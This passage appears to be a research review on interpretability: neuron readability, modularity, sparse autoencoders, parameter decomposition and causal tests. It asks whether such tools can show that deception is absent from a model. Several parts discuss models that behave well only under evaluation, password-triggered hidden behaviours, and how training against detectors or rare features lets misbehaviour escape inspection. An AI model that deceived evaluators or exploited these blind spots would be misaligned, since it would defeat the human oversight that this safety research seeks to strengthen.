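To test how many neurons matter at a time, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which components drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped the results into modes, or distinct roles the neuron plays. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others.

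Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. In the most demanding test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with the judge's guesses, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement of this kind would have undone.

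These are good results for descriptions of about a sentence, but they are weaker evidence than they look for someone checking a model. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on active and inactive passages alike. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so only about one flag in fifty would be right. The 2.9% is an average over text, which can hide a large effect on a few unusual passages. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. A rare mode hardly affects average scores, but someone looking for hidden behaviour would need to know about it.

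The 7.8% figure also omits a shared expert that works on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts but left the shared expert intact. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%, which is still sparse, though less so than 7.8%.

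The router may also account for part of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. Sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective, because any neuron will seem to specialize if it is shown only similar tokens. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the effect may not occur there.

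### What a neuron writes

Most of this evidence is about what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what neurons contribute to the output. Shone and Dunlap did this work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, outside Goodfire. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, so it can only move the stream along a single line, however many inputs it responds to.

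In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are otherwise unrelated, but their answers are John the Ripper and John, and the neuron promotes the token "John" in both cases. An automatic description of the inputs that activate it does not mention "John". Under the older standard of judging neurons by their inputs, this neuron is polysemantic, even though it has one clear effect on the output.

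Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than saying that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The John neuron does not contribute two unrelated concepts at once, but someone who knew only that it promotes "John" could not predict that it is active for a question about passwords. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so a label for a neuron's output does not have to change from layer to layer.

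Their result about facts shows that distributed knowledge can still be readable, although people often confuse being distributed with being unreadable. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. A checker could therefore make sense of each neuron's contribution, but could not switch off one of them and conclude that the fact was gone.

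### Small circuits for known behaviours

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown in January that a few neurons can account for a simple behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the verb should be "have" and not "has". From 300 pairs of sentences they estimated how much each neuron contributed to the choice, and kept the top scorers as the circuit *C*. They then fixed every other neuron at its average activation and measured *m*(*C*), the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

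$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *M* is the whole model and ∅ is the model with all the neurons fixed. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does the job alone. The opposite test fixes the neurons inside the circuit and leaves the others free, which should bring the score to 0 if the circuit is complete. About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, over 40 held-out pairs per task.

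Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller than circuits built from neurons. Earlier researchers had thought neurons gave much larger circuits, partly because they measured the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed. Measuring the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing them changed the answer.

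In both tasks, the researchers knew the right answer beforehand, and the circuit is complete only with respect to that answer. Researchers can't measure completeness this way for misalignment that nobody has thought of, because they have no answer to compare against.

### Bigger models, more neurons per token

inneratom-ai also asked whether Goodfire's sparsity result holds for models of other sizes. The group took 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and counted how many neurons each one had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share of neurons fell with size in all four families of dense models (those without a router). In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the models grew much faster than the share fell, so the number of neurons rose.

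| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

This doesn't refute Cammarata, because a model could use 286,000 neurons on a token and have a clear label for every one. inneratom-ai says it will test the 90% figure later. The count matters because it determines how much there is to read. An answer of 2,000 tokens from the largest Gemma 3 model would involve about 570 million neuron activations, so only another program could read them all. If 3% of the neurons had no explanation, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, about 8,600 unexplained neurons would be used on every token.

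### Readable neurons in a crowded stream

Neurons could be readable even if superposition is common elsewhere in the model. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) defends this view for well-trained models near their full capacity. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it, so it needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and doubts that a network could correct the errors efficiently enough to make it worthwhile. Linsefors also cites a count of active components in the MLP layers, which was lower than the number of neurons. The count came from parameter decomposition, a method that splits up weights instead of activations.

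If Linsefors is right, the difficulty moves from the neurons to the connections between them. A neuron influences a later one directly to the extent that the vector it writes, $w_i$, overlaps with the direction the later one reads, $r_j$:

$$v_{ij} = r_j \cdot w_i$$

In a crowded stream, most pairs of components overlap a little, whether or not the connection between them does anything useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this would mislead an inspector even if every component had a perfect label, because a large weight can join two components that are never active together on ordinary text. Anthropic researchers had earlier noticed many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. Deleting such connections gives an inspector a simpler picture of the model, but an inspector who wants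 to rule out a behaviour can't simply delete them, because they may have an effect on an input that activates both components.

### What labels would give a verifier

If Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, a large part of the feature list that Elhage and colleagues thought necessary for ruling out a behaviour would come with the model. This would be progress. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons already help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

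The critics mostly object to larger claims than this one. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone, according to *Media Monitor*. That can be true even if 90% of poles have one main job, since naming a part is only a small step towards knowing what it does with all the others. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. That criticism was fairer in October, before the November papers tested parts of the essay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Cammarata himself has said that it is not a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

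Labels also depend on the text researchers used to write them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks how accurate Goodfire's descriptions would be on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. Safety researchers most need accurate labels on these inputs, but a neuron that represents "Colorado" in ten billion tokens of ordinary text might represent something else there.

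We also can't always predict what two parts do together from correct labels for each. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change what it does. Each vector in a pair steered the model to its own task, but their sum steered it to a third, unrelated task. The experiment shows that a current language model can respond to a sum in a way that nobody would guess from the parts. It doesn't show that neurons commonly combine in this way, because Hewitt looked for such vectors on purpose.

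For alignment, how the neurons combine matters most. One of Santos-Grueiro's two models always complies, and the other complies only under evaluation. Both might have a neuron for "this is a test" and neurons for following and ignoring instructions, all correctly labeled. The models could have identical lists of neurons and differ only in the weights that connect them.

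## Do trained networks divide into separate parts?

If two models can have identical lists of neurons and differ only in how the neurons connect, a checker has to study the connections too. This would be much easier if the connections formed modules, because the checker could study one module at a time, along with the few signals that pass between modules.

Researchers have looked for modules in three ways, which can give different answers about the same network. Some look for clusters in the weights, without asking what the clusters do. Others delete part of the network and check whether one function fails while another still works. A third group looks for separate sets of directions in activation space, called subspaces, with each subspace serving one function. Every neuron may contribute to all of these subspaces.

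### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. To score a division of the neurons into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, they used the normalised cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \text{rest})}{\text{vol}(X_i)}$$

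Here *W* is the total strength of the links that leave a group. The volume is the sum of all the links of each neuron in the group, so a link inside the group counts twice, once from each end. A low score means that most connections are inside the groups.

Suppose six neurons form two triangles, with links of strength 1 inside each triangle. These links give each triangle a volume of 6. If one link of strength 0.1 joins the triangles, the score is 0.1/6.1 + 0.1/6.1, or about 0.03. If three links of strength 1 join them, it is 3/9 + 3/9, or about 0.67. (A layered network contains no triangles, because its neurons connect only to neighbouring layers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

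Filan and colleagues divided each network into 12 groups of neurons and added up the share of each group's links that led to other groups, so a lower score means more separate groups. A network with no structure, divided into equal groups, would score about 11, since 11/12 of each group's links would lead elsewhere. Their fully connected networks scored 10.2 to 10.4 before training, and most scored lower afterwards. But a few large weights can lower the score by themselves, so the researchers also compared each trained network with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Small image classifiers often scored lower than all 50 copies if training included dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, or pruning, which deletes weak weights. Six large image models from other researchers reliably scored lower than 99 out of 100 copies. Mid-sized networks usually scored no lower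 than their copies.

The clusters seem to depend partly on the task. In one experiment, each input was two images side by side. Some networks had to add the two images' class numbers, so they could process each half separately. These networks were more clusterable, relative to their shuffled copies, than networks trained on pairs from the same class.

However, a trained network can be more modular than shuffled copies of itself without being very modular. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study, called the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The score also doesn't measure what the network computes. Two strong connections that always cancel each other out still count as communication between groups, and a clearly separated cluster may have no function that anyone can describe.

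### Deleting weights to find functions

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead started with a subtask and looked for the weights that perform it. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. The mask had to preserve the chosen subtask with as few weights as possible, so the weights it kept were the network's part for that subtask. They masked weights rather than neurons because separate computations can share a neuron, and grouping neurons would then miss the separation.

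One of their networks either added or multiplied two numbers, depending on an extra input. Its hidden layers used largely different weights for the two operations. Another network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, and it learned addition separately for each pair instead of reusing the same weights. Deleting the weights for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second pair stayed at 94%. After the same test on a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, accuracy was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second.

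So these networks specialised, but they duplicated parts instead of reusing them. This makes it harder to verify that an unwanted behaviour has been removed. Someone might find and delete the weights behind the behaviour and see it disappear in tests, although a duplicate part still produces it on other inputs.

### Shared neurons, separate directions

In October 2026, Saha, Bergen and Khosla argued in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that functions can be separable even when they share every neuron. Suppose *a* and *b* are signals for two functions, neuron 1 has the activation *a* + *b*, and neuron 2 has *a* + 2*b*. Deleting either neuron damages both functions. But subtracting neuron 1 from neuron 2 gives *b*, and subtracting neuron 2 from twice neuron 1 gives *a*. A checker who uses these two combinations as coordinates can remove one signal and leave the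 other intact. No rotation would achieve this, because the directions for the two signals, (1, 1) and (1, 2), are not perpendicular.

Saha and colleagues multiplied a network's activations *h* by a learned matrix *Q* and split the result into three blocks:

$$Qh = [z_A,\ z_B,\ z_{\text{rest}}]$$

The first two blocks should serve functions A and B, respectively, and the third holds everything else. They compared three kinds of matrix. The most restricted only reorders the neurons, the next can also rotate the space, and the most flexible can be any invertible matrix that does not stretch some directions too much more than others. To test a split, they set one block to zero, converted the result back to neuron activations, and let the network continue. They required a double dissociation, a standard from neuropsychology in which removing A's block must harm A and spare B, and removing B's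 block must do the reverse.

They ran this test on small recurrent networks with 256 neurons. In one task, the network received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report whichever one a context signal asked for. Guessing would give 50%. With the invertible matrix, the average accuracies over ten networks were:

| Block removed | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
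| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Everything else | 72% | 72% |

The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, and a perfect separation would score 1. Here it is about 0.31 − 0.04, or roughly 0.28. Reordering or rotating the neurons gave an index near zero. In a network trained on eleven tasks, the index for two unrelated tasks was 0 for single neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after an invertible map.

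A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network itself doesn't have, but the controls are good evidence against this. Random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts scored below 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored about 0.01. Pairs of tasks that shared part of their computation did not separate either, with a highest index of about 0.05 in any setting. This supports the method, but it is a problem for alignment, because an honest answer and a deceptive one probably rely on much of the same knowledge and planning, so they may be more like the pairs that did not separate.

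The evidence from language models is weaker. The paper's abstract says that ablation separates syntax from semantics, but Saha and colleagues ablated only the recurrent networks. For language models, they checked whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in the "syntax" block shared its grammar, and whether those in the "semantics" block shared its meaning. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, reordering neurons gave neither block an advantage at its own task. With an invertible map, the advantage was 0.95 for syntax and 0.79 for semantics, out of a maximum of 1.

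But even if a researcher can read two kinds of information separately, the model may not use them separately. In the motion-and-colour networks, one direction predicted the motion evidence well and another predicted the colour evidence, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The method also needs two already named functions, with examples of each, so it can't find unknown ones. Both tasks also depend on the block for everything else, since removing it lowered performance on each by about 15 points.

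### A hub inside Claude

Anthropic has found a different kind of division in much larger models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they estimated the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. They define an activation's J-space component as the part that a few of these directions, usually 25 at most, can reproduce. This component accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

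They then removed the ten strongest of these directions at each token, across a band of layers. With the widest band, accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that need an unstated intermediate step. Sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage were almost unaffected. In a more targeted test, the researchers swapped the model's "Spanish" direction for its "French" one while it read a Spanish passage. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

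This gives Gurnee and colleagues causal evidence of a functional division in a commercial language model, which Saha and colleagues do not have. But the J-space is hardly a module, because it is unusually well connected to the rest of the model. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify its directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and some attention heads specialise in copying its contents between tokens. Gurnee and colleagues also say they offer no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules in the rest of the model's processing. The J-space is a useful place to check for misalignment, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass it.

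### Two networks that draw the same skull

None of this organisation is visible from a network's behaviour. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration, using networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small network drew each picture by converting each pixel's coordinates into a colour. An evolutionary algorithm mutated the networks' weights and wiring without a target image. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

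Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into an equivalent layered network, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it to draw the same skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The copy looked the same as the original.

The networks' only inputs are pixel positions, so each neuron's response to every possible input can be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures showed left-right symmetry from the early layers onward, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the pictures were patchworks with no symmetry until the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the copy distorted the image incoherently.

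They call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce this in large models too.

Kumar and colleagues may have found disorder in the copy because they looked at it in the wrong coordinates, and the results of Saha and colleagues strengthen this objection. Kumar and colleagues tried one alternative set of coordinates, from principal component analysis, and still found disorder, but a more general linear map might still reveal order. Their better evidence comes from changing the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the activations are described. The evolved skull still varied in meaningful ways, but the copy did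 not.

The evidence for large models is only suggestive. GPT-3, for example, could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. By the paper's own reasoning, we can't tell from the improvement whether GPT-4 has one general method of adding or just more special cases.

The skull example shows that even a complete test of behaviour may not reveal how a network is organised. The two networks match over the whole image, and they will never receive any other inputs. If no one ever changed them, the difference in their organisation would not matter for safety. But developers keep training language models after testing them. Good behaviour before an update therefore doesn't show that the model has separable parts, or that the update will affect only the part it is meant to change.

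### Why modules arise, and why they often don't

Evolution has produced many modules in living things, such as hearts and kidneys, but it doesn't always produce tidy networks. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, who used Picbreeder's algorithm to evolve networks towards fixed target images. These networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the original networks. The pressures on a network may therefore matter more than whether evolution or gradient descent shaped it.

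A changing goal is one such pressure. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved tiny networks to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained certain patterns. When the goal stayed fixed, the networks did not divide into modules. When it alternated between "both halves" and "either half", they evolved one module for each half and a small part that combined the answers, and only that last part had to change at each switch. The effect may be fragile, since a 2022 attempt to replicate it mostly failed. Language models learn many different tasks, but training usually mixes them together, so there may be little pressure to change one skill while leaving the others alone.

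The need to limit wiring is another pressure towards modularity, because connections in a brain take up space and energy. When Clune, Mouret and Lipson added a penalty for connections to a similar simulation in 2013, modules evolved even under a fixed goal. An ordinary artificial network has no such penalty, because a dense layer includes every connection whether or not it is useful. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, can even favour spreading a signal over more connections. If two connections carry the same signal, replacing one weight of 1 with two weights of 0.5 cuts the penalty from 1 to 0.5, whereas a fixed penalty per connection would double. Pruning is closer to a penalty on wiring. Filan and colleagues found that it made fully connected networks more clusterable, but in small convolutional networks it did not improve the comparison with shuffled copies.

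The most basic reason is that the usual training objective doesn't reward separability. It measures only outputs, so a network with separable parts and one without them get the same score if their outputs match. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* that gradient descent produced orderly networks for drawing pictures only at certain depths and with certain sparse wirings. When they kept key parts of an evolved network's wiring and retrained the other weights from random values, some of the symmetry returned.

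Reusing a part is harder still, because the network has to learn to send information to it. Csordás and colleagues suggest that learning this is difficult when the same weights must both route information and transform it, so a second copy may be easier to learn. The order of learning may also matter. The images that the skull evolved from were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later features could build on the symmetry. A language model is trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, and Kumar and colleagues speculate that it may develop separate arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to use.

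Gradient descent can produce more order when the objective rewards it. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) rewarded a network for having activations that a second network could compress. The first network drew almost the same butterfly as a conventionally trained network, but its internal patterns were much more regular.

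## Can interpretability tools show that something is absent from a network?

A developer who wants to rule out that a model deceives its users has to show that something is absent from it. There is a simple argument that current methods can't do this:

1. A misaligned model may behave well in every test, so passing the tests doesn't show that it is aligned.
2. The developer therefore has to look inside the model.
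3. The inside has no labelled parts, so researchers have to infer what the parts are and what they do.
4. They may miss a part, divide the network up in the wrong way, or give a part the wrong label.
5. A search that finds no deception is therefore compatible with deception being there.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made an early version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that an AI that understands its situation can choose outputs that deceive its overseers, even about whether it understands its situation. He also argued that developers have no general way to give a network a particular inner property, or to verify that it has one. When they look inside, they find "giant inscrutable matrices", and a plot of a layer's attention doesn't show whether the model is planning to kill people. He added that the model's concepts may be too alien to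 translate into human ones, and that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that the detector misses.

The essay's claim that nobody has any idea what goes on inside these networks is now out of date. The readable neurons in Qwen and Llama models also count against the claim that the concepts are utterly alien, at least for today's models. But the five steps only require that researchers' understanding of the networks is incomplete. Yudkowsky was also asking for a justified belief that a powerful AI would not kill literally everyone, which is much less than verification. A tool could help a great deal to justify that belief even if it couldn't show that something is absent from a network.

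### Rewriting activations as a short list

The best-known tool for finding a network's features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, save the activation vector *x* from one layer at each token, and train the autoencoder on these vectors. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns *x* into a list *f* with one number per dictionary item, and a decoder rebuilds *x* from that list:

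$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction for one item, and there are many more items than dimensions. A common training loss rewards accuracy and penalizes using many items:

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A larger λ gives shorter lists and worse reconstructions. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking *f* and lengthening the directions. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies the method to a model of brain recordings, drops the penalty and instead keeps only the *k* largest numbers in the list. After training, a person or another model labels each item by reading the texts that activate it.

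Neither term of the loss depends on what the model does with *x*, so the autoencoder can learn the wrong list of features. Suppose again that three features A, B and C point 120 degrees apart in a plane. When A and B are both active with value 1, their sum is a vector of length 1 halfway between them. Describing it as "A plus B" uses two items and adds 2λ to the loss. Now suppose the dictionary also has an item for each pair of features. If each of the six items has a direction *v* and the activation ReLU(2*v*·*x* − 1), the autoencoder reconstructs every input with one or two active features exactly, using a single item that adds only λ. It therefore gets a lower loss with six items than with the three real features. The item for A also switches off whenever B is active, so an inspector who monitored that item would miss many cases of A.

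### What the dictionary leaves out

Researchers usually report how much of the variance in the activations an SAE reproduces. This figure can be very misleading because in some models a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance, and an SAE can score well by reproducing that direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance in the other directions. Those directions hold only about 0.1% of the total variance, so missing a third of that barely affects the score. Across the models in the study, SAEs with 64 active items missed 12–33% of this remaining variance, though they did better than principal component analysis with the same number of components.

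The error also depends on the layer. On the prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the unexplained share rose from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22. To study circuits made of SAE features without changing the model's behaviour, the researchers added the error back in:

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

The model then works exactly as before, but *e* is an unlabeled vector. An unexplained share of 20% doesn't mean a 20% chance of missing a dangerous feature. The error could be mostly noise, or it could include a weak signal that determines what the model does, and an inspector can't tell which from the dictionary.

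### Tracing computations

An SAE describes the state of one layer but not how the model computed it. Transcoders are meant to describe that computation. They use the same two equations as an SAE, but they take the input of an MLP layer and learn to predict its output. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of all later MLP layers.

In circuit tracing, researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders and draw a graph of the computation on one prompt. As with neurons, the direct link between two nodes depends on how much the direction one writes overlaps with the direction the other reads. The link's strength on the prompt is this overlap times the first node's activation. By following the strong links back from the output, researchers can see intermediate steps, such as identifying the state when a question names a city and asks for the capital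 of its state.

Because a graph covers one prompt, it can't show what a model never does. It also has error terms, and the standard method takes the attention patterns as given, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that because a transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it imitates, it is hard to predict from the transcoder how the layer will behave on a different kind of text. Half of these researchers work at Goodfire, and the paper presents a rival method, but the objection is sound because a transcoder learns to match the layer only on its training text.

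### Splitting up the weights

A rival method, parameter decomposition, divides the model's weights instead of its activations. One motivation is that different parts of a model may read the same activations in different ways. One circuit might read a vector as "Oslo", while another reads it as "cold", "coastal" and "expensive". A single dictionary of features would make one of these circuits look simple and the other complicated. By starting from the weights, researchers can find what each circuit reads from the vector.

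*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires the components to add up to the original weights, to be as simple as possible, and to be such that the model needs only a few of them on any input. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. At every token, a separate network gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The researchers multiply each piece by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1, and train the decomposition so that the model's output barely changes. A piece with importance 1 is always kept in full, while a piece with importance 0 can be kept, removed or scaled to any degree in between.

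The output has to stay roughly the same under every combination of these changes. Suppose two supposedly unimportant pieces have large effects that cancel out. A test that removed all such pieces at once would miss them, but removing only one of the two would reveal that both matter. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues try random ones and also run an adversary that searches for the most damaging one. Their method is unusually relevant to claims of absence because it directly tries to disprove that nothing outside the list matters on a given input.

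They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, of which the model needed 205 per token on average. The results were as follows:

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Share of training compute at which the original model was as good |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the small remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
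| Unimportant pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 10% for GPT-4 with a single layer replaced by an SAE of 16 million items. Their own method replaces nearly all of a very small model, and the comparison assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well.

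The adversary's results were worse. The KL divergence between the altered and original outputs, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ, was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. Deleting all the model's weight matrices gives about 67. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a faithful decomposition should withstand every attack of this kind. Still, an adversarial search can find combinations of "unimportant" pieces that severely disrupt the model's output, so their list of important pieces doesn't yet support the claim that the others don't matter.

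The method does better in two other respects. The October version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a fuller account of a pair of pieces that makes the model attend to recent words. This pair works across several attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, so someone who studied one head at a time would see only part of it. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the researchers made eight times as many available, whereas transcoders used nearly all their extra items, mostly to split existing features into narrower ones. But some pieces still seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether their input was positive or negative.

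### Rare features

An inspector can infer from any of these inventories that something is absent from the network only if the inventory is complete, its labels are right, and the inspector knows that no conflicting inventory fits equally well.

Finding every feature in a network is hard because dangerous features may be rare. A feature that is active on one token in ten million will appear only about 100 times in a billion tokens. Learning it also does little to reduce an autoencoder's average error. Learning an equally strong feature that is active on one token in 10,000 reduces the error a thousand times as much, and learning several narrower versions of a common feature may do the same. The autoencoder can therefore keep lowering its loss for a long time without learning the rare feature.

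Parameter decomposition has a similar blind spot. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use only if its average importance exceeds one in a million. They would not count a piece that has full importance on one token in ten million and zero on the rest. This cutoff is sensible for describing a small model but would be bad for ruling out a hidden behaviour.

More text helps only if the feature is active somewhere in it. As with behavioural tests, a feature that never activates in a billion randomly chosen tokens could still have a true frequency of up to about three in a billion. If a particular password triggers the behaviour, ordinary text may never include it, however much the inspector collects.

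### Many explanations for one network

Even a complete inventory might not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers deleted parts of this network in every possible way and found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers on their own. They found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

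Different explanations of the same network can contain different steps, which makes it hard to establish that a step is absent. For example, a network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Only the first method has a step that checks whether both inputs are true. If both methods fit the network equally well, there is no clear answer to whether it performs that check. There could also be no clear answer to whether a language model checks whether someone is watching it.

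As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which must use the same weights for many tasks. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, its small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that language models may differ, but nobody can repeat the exhaustive search on one because finding circuits soon requires too much computation as networks grow.

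Intervening on a network might show whether something is absent from it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a network's internal states play the same roles as the variables in a guessed algorithm. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its state with the state from another input, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

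Geiger and colleagues' simplest example is a network that computes "P and Q". Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if their sum is more than 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94. Suppose we replace the first neuron's value with 0.60, its value for the input (1, 1). If that neuron stood for P, both P and Q would now be true. But the sum is only 1.54, so the network still outputs "false". If we undo the rotation before making the swap, the output is correct every time. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find such a rotation, so it can test for variables that are spread over many neurons. Geiger and colleagues used it to get 100% accuracy on a network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether the pairs have the same relation, meaning the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both.

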